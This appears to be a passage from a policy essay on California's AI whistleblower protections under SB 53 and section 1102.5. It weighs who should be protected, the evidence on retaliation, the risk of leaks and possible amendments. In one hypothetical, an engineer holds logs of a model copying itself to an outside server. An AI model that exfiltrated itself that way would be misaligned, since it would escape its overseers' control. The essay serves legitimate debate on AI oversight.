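Supporters of protecting only safety staff argue that these employees will write better-informed reports and that fewer reports will mean less disruption. Investigating a false alarm may take safety engineers away from other work and delay a useful product, and a state office with little AI expertise may spend weeks on a misunderstanding.

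The requirement of reasonable cause already deals with much of the problem of bad reports. A recruiter who hears a rumour at lunch that a model can design bioweapons probably lacks reasonable cause to believe it. An engineer on the computing cluster who has logs of a model copying itself to an outside server has reasonable cause, whatever her job title. Reasonable cause matters only once there is a lawsuit, while limiting protection to safety staff discourages bad reports from the start, but that limit discourages the engineer with the logs as much as the recruiter.

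Two whistleblower lawyers argue in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that SB 53 does not protect most AI workers or cover most kinds of harm, including biased hiring software, rising energy costs from data centres and damage to children's mental health. They slightly understate California law, since SB 53 also protects workers who report breaches of its transparency duties, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports unlawful discrimination. Their criticism holds for harms that are lawful and outside the catastrophic categories. A product designer who learns that a chatbot is making vulnerable teenagers more isolated may have no law to cite, and the catastrophic-risk team may not know about the problem.

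Safety staff may also work for a company that the dedicated provisions do not cover. The three trade groups argued that SB 53 should focus on the risk a model poses, not the size of its developer. They quoted the governor's expert group, which had warned that small companies such as the Chinese firm DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The trade groups were objecting to the revenue threshold for safety duties, but their reasoning is also an argument against tying whistleblower rights to a computing threshold. A biologist at a start-up whose specialised model needed far less than 10^26 operations cannot rely on section 1107.1, however dangerous the model might be. She would be covered if the general law protected reports of danger, but the trade groups opposed protecting reports of anything other than illegality.

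### Fear and the cost of losing a job

Some AI staff probably stay silent out of fear. The anonymous signatures on the Right to Warn letter and the answers to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey suggest this, though neither shows how common the fear is.

Estimates of how often retaliation happens vary widely. Modesitt cites a study of corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004, in which 82% of employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. She contrasts it with a 2011 survey in which only 22% of employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Part of the gap is probably due to what people reported, since exposing a major fraud threatens a company more than complaining about a colleague's expenses. A researcher who tells the Attorney General that her lab's main product could kill thousands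 of people is more like the fraud whistleblowers.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether the cost of losing a job affects reporting. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly for workers without changing their legal rights. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints concerned real problems. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

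This is better evidence than a survey because it measures what employees did rather than what they said they feared. But it concerns workplace safety, where an inspector can visit the site and look at the machine. Unemployment benefits would also matter little to an AI engineer with $2 million in unvested shares. Some AI whistleblowers have found good jobs quickly, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his wealth to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI. Their examples are weak evidence of how colleagues with sick children, expensive mortgages or visas that depend on their employer would act.

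The finding by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also gives more support to remedies that replace lost income soon after a dismissal, as unemployment benefits do, than to retaliation claims, which may take five years and then fail. The closest equivalent to those benefits in California law is a temporary court order that continues an employee's salary and share vesting during the case. Both Section 1107.1 and the general law allow such orders. If the aim is to make safety staff less afraid, faster help with lost income may matter more than a separate right to sue.

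### Subjective terms, weak claims and leaks

The trade groups complained that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry", which they thought would set a poor precedent and cause confusion. But Congress has passed whistleblower laws for single industries for decades, so the precedent is not new, and Sarbanes-Oxley, which the groups cited as proof that existing law was adequate, is also limited to one subject. Their point about confusion was stronger. A covered employee in California may now have to compare two statutes with different recipients, trade-secret rules and remedies before reporting a concern.

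They also called the wording about a specific and substantial danger "inherently subjective". They argued that people in research and development may disagree significantly about what is risky, so the law should protect only reports of illegality, where the lines are clear. AI researchers do disagree about risk, sometimes sharply. But legality can also be unclear, as Manuel Contreras's reasonable mistake about the Equal Pay Act showed.

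The threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries probably makes the uncertainty worse, though legislators may have hoped it would reassure companies. A company that wants to fire an employee cannot easily predict whether a court will think she reasonably feared 40 casualties or 60. Luskin expects the law's many qualifications to make litigation long and expensive, and prefers S. 1792, which has no such threshold. She and the trade groups thus agree that the definition is hard to apply, but disagree about whether the state should protect fewer warnings or more.

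A danger standard may also tempt an employee who expects to lose her job to write a warning just for the protection. The reasonable cause requirement is one safeguard, since an invented danger would not meet it. The employer can also win by proving that it would have fired her anyway, and a record of poor performance from before her warning would help.

A law covering all employees of a dozen AI companies would also be unlikely to produce many claims. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff at every listed company in the United States, yet OSHA completed 114 cases under it in fiscal year 2023, down from 163 in 2018. That fall could mean less retaliation or less faith in the process. OSHA completed 66 cases under the airline law in 2023 and 16 under the nuclear one. These figures do not count reports that employees made without facing retaliation, which could take up far more of a company's time.

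Leaks are a more serious concern. The trade groups that raised it worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the companies' own risk summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. An employee's letter explaining how a model helps to make a nerve agent could do as much damage if it leaked. If every employee of a lab could send such details to any public body, there would be more copies in more inboxes. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving employees a secure way to contact officials with suitable training, and by protecting employees if they leave out the most dangerous details. Limiting protection to safety staff does less to prevent leaks, because safety staff are the ones who know those details.

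### Amending section 1102.5

The Legislature could solve most of these problems by amending section 1102.5 to protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It would also need to let employees reveal trade secrets to officials when they report such a danger. Frontier developers could keep their extra duties on notices, contracts and anonymous channels, but the channels would be open to all staff. These changes would protect the cluster engineer with the logs and a researcher who warned that a model could kill everyone in a small office. Contractors would still need a separate amendment, since section 1102.5 covers employees. Congress would also be less likely to preempt a change to the general law, because its June draft would have exempted generally applicable laws.

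A general law would also burden employers outside AI. A warehouse worker could claim protection for warning that lawfully stored chemicals endanger the neighbourhood, and some of these warnings would be wrong. New York has had a similar rule since 2022 and Illinois since 2025, so California could study their experience before deciding.

If legislators found this too ambitious, they could return to the July 2025 version of SB 53, which protected any employee of the developers it covered. Striking the word "covered" from section 1107.1 would end the argument about job duties without affecting other industries, though the casualty threshold would remain. Repealing the dedicated provisions without first changing the general law would be worse than doing nothing, because a safety researcher in California who warned of a catastrophic risk that broke no law would have no state retaliation statute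 to rely on.
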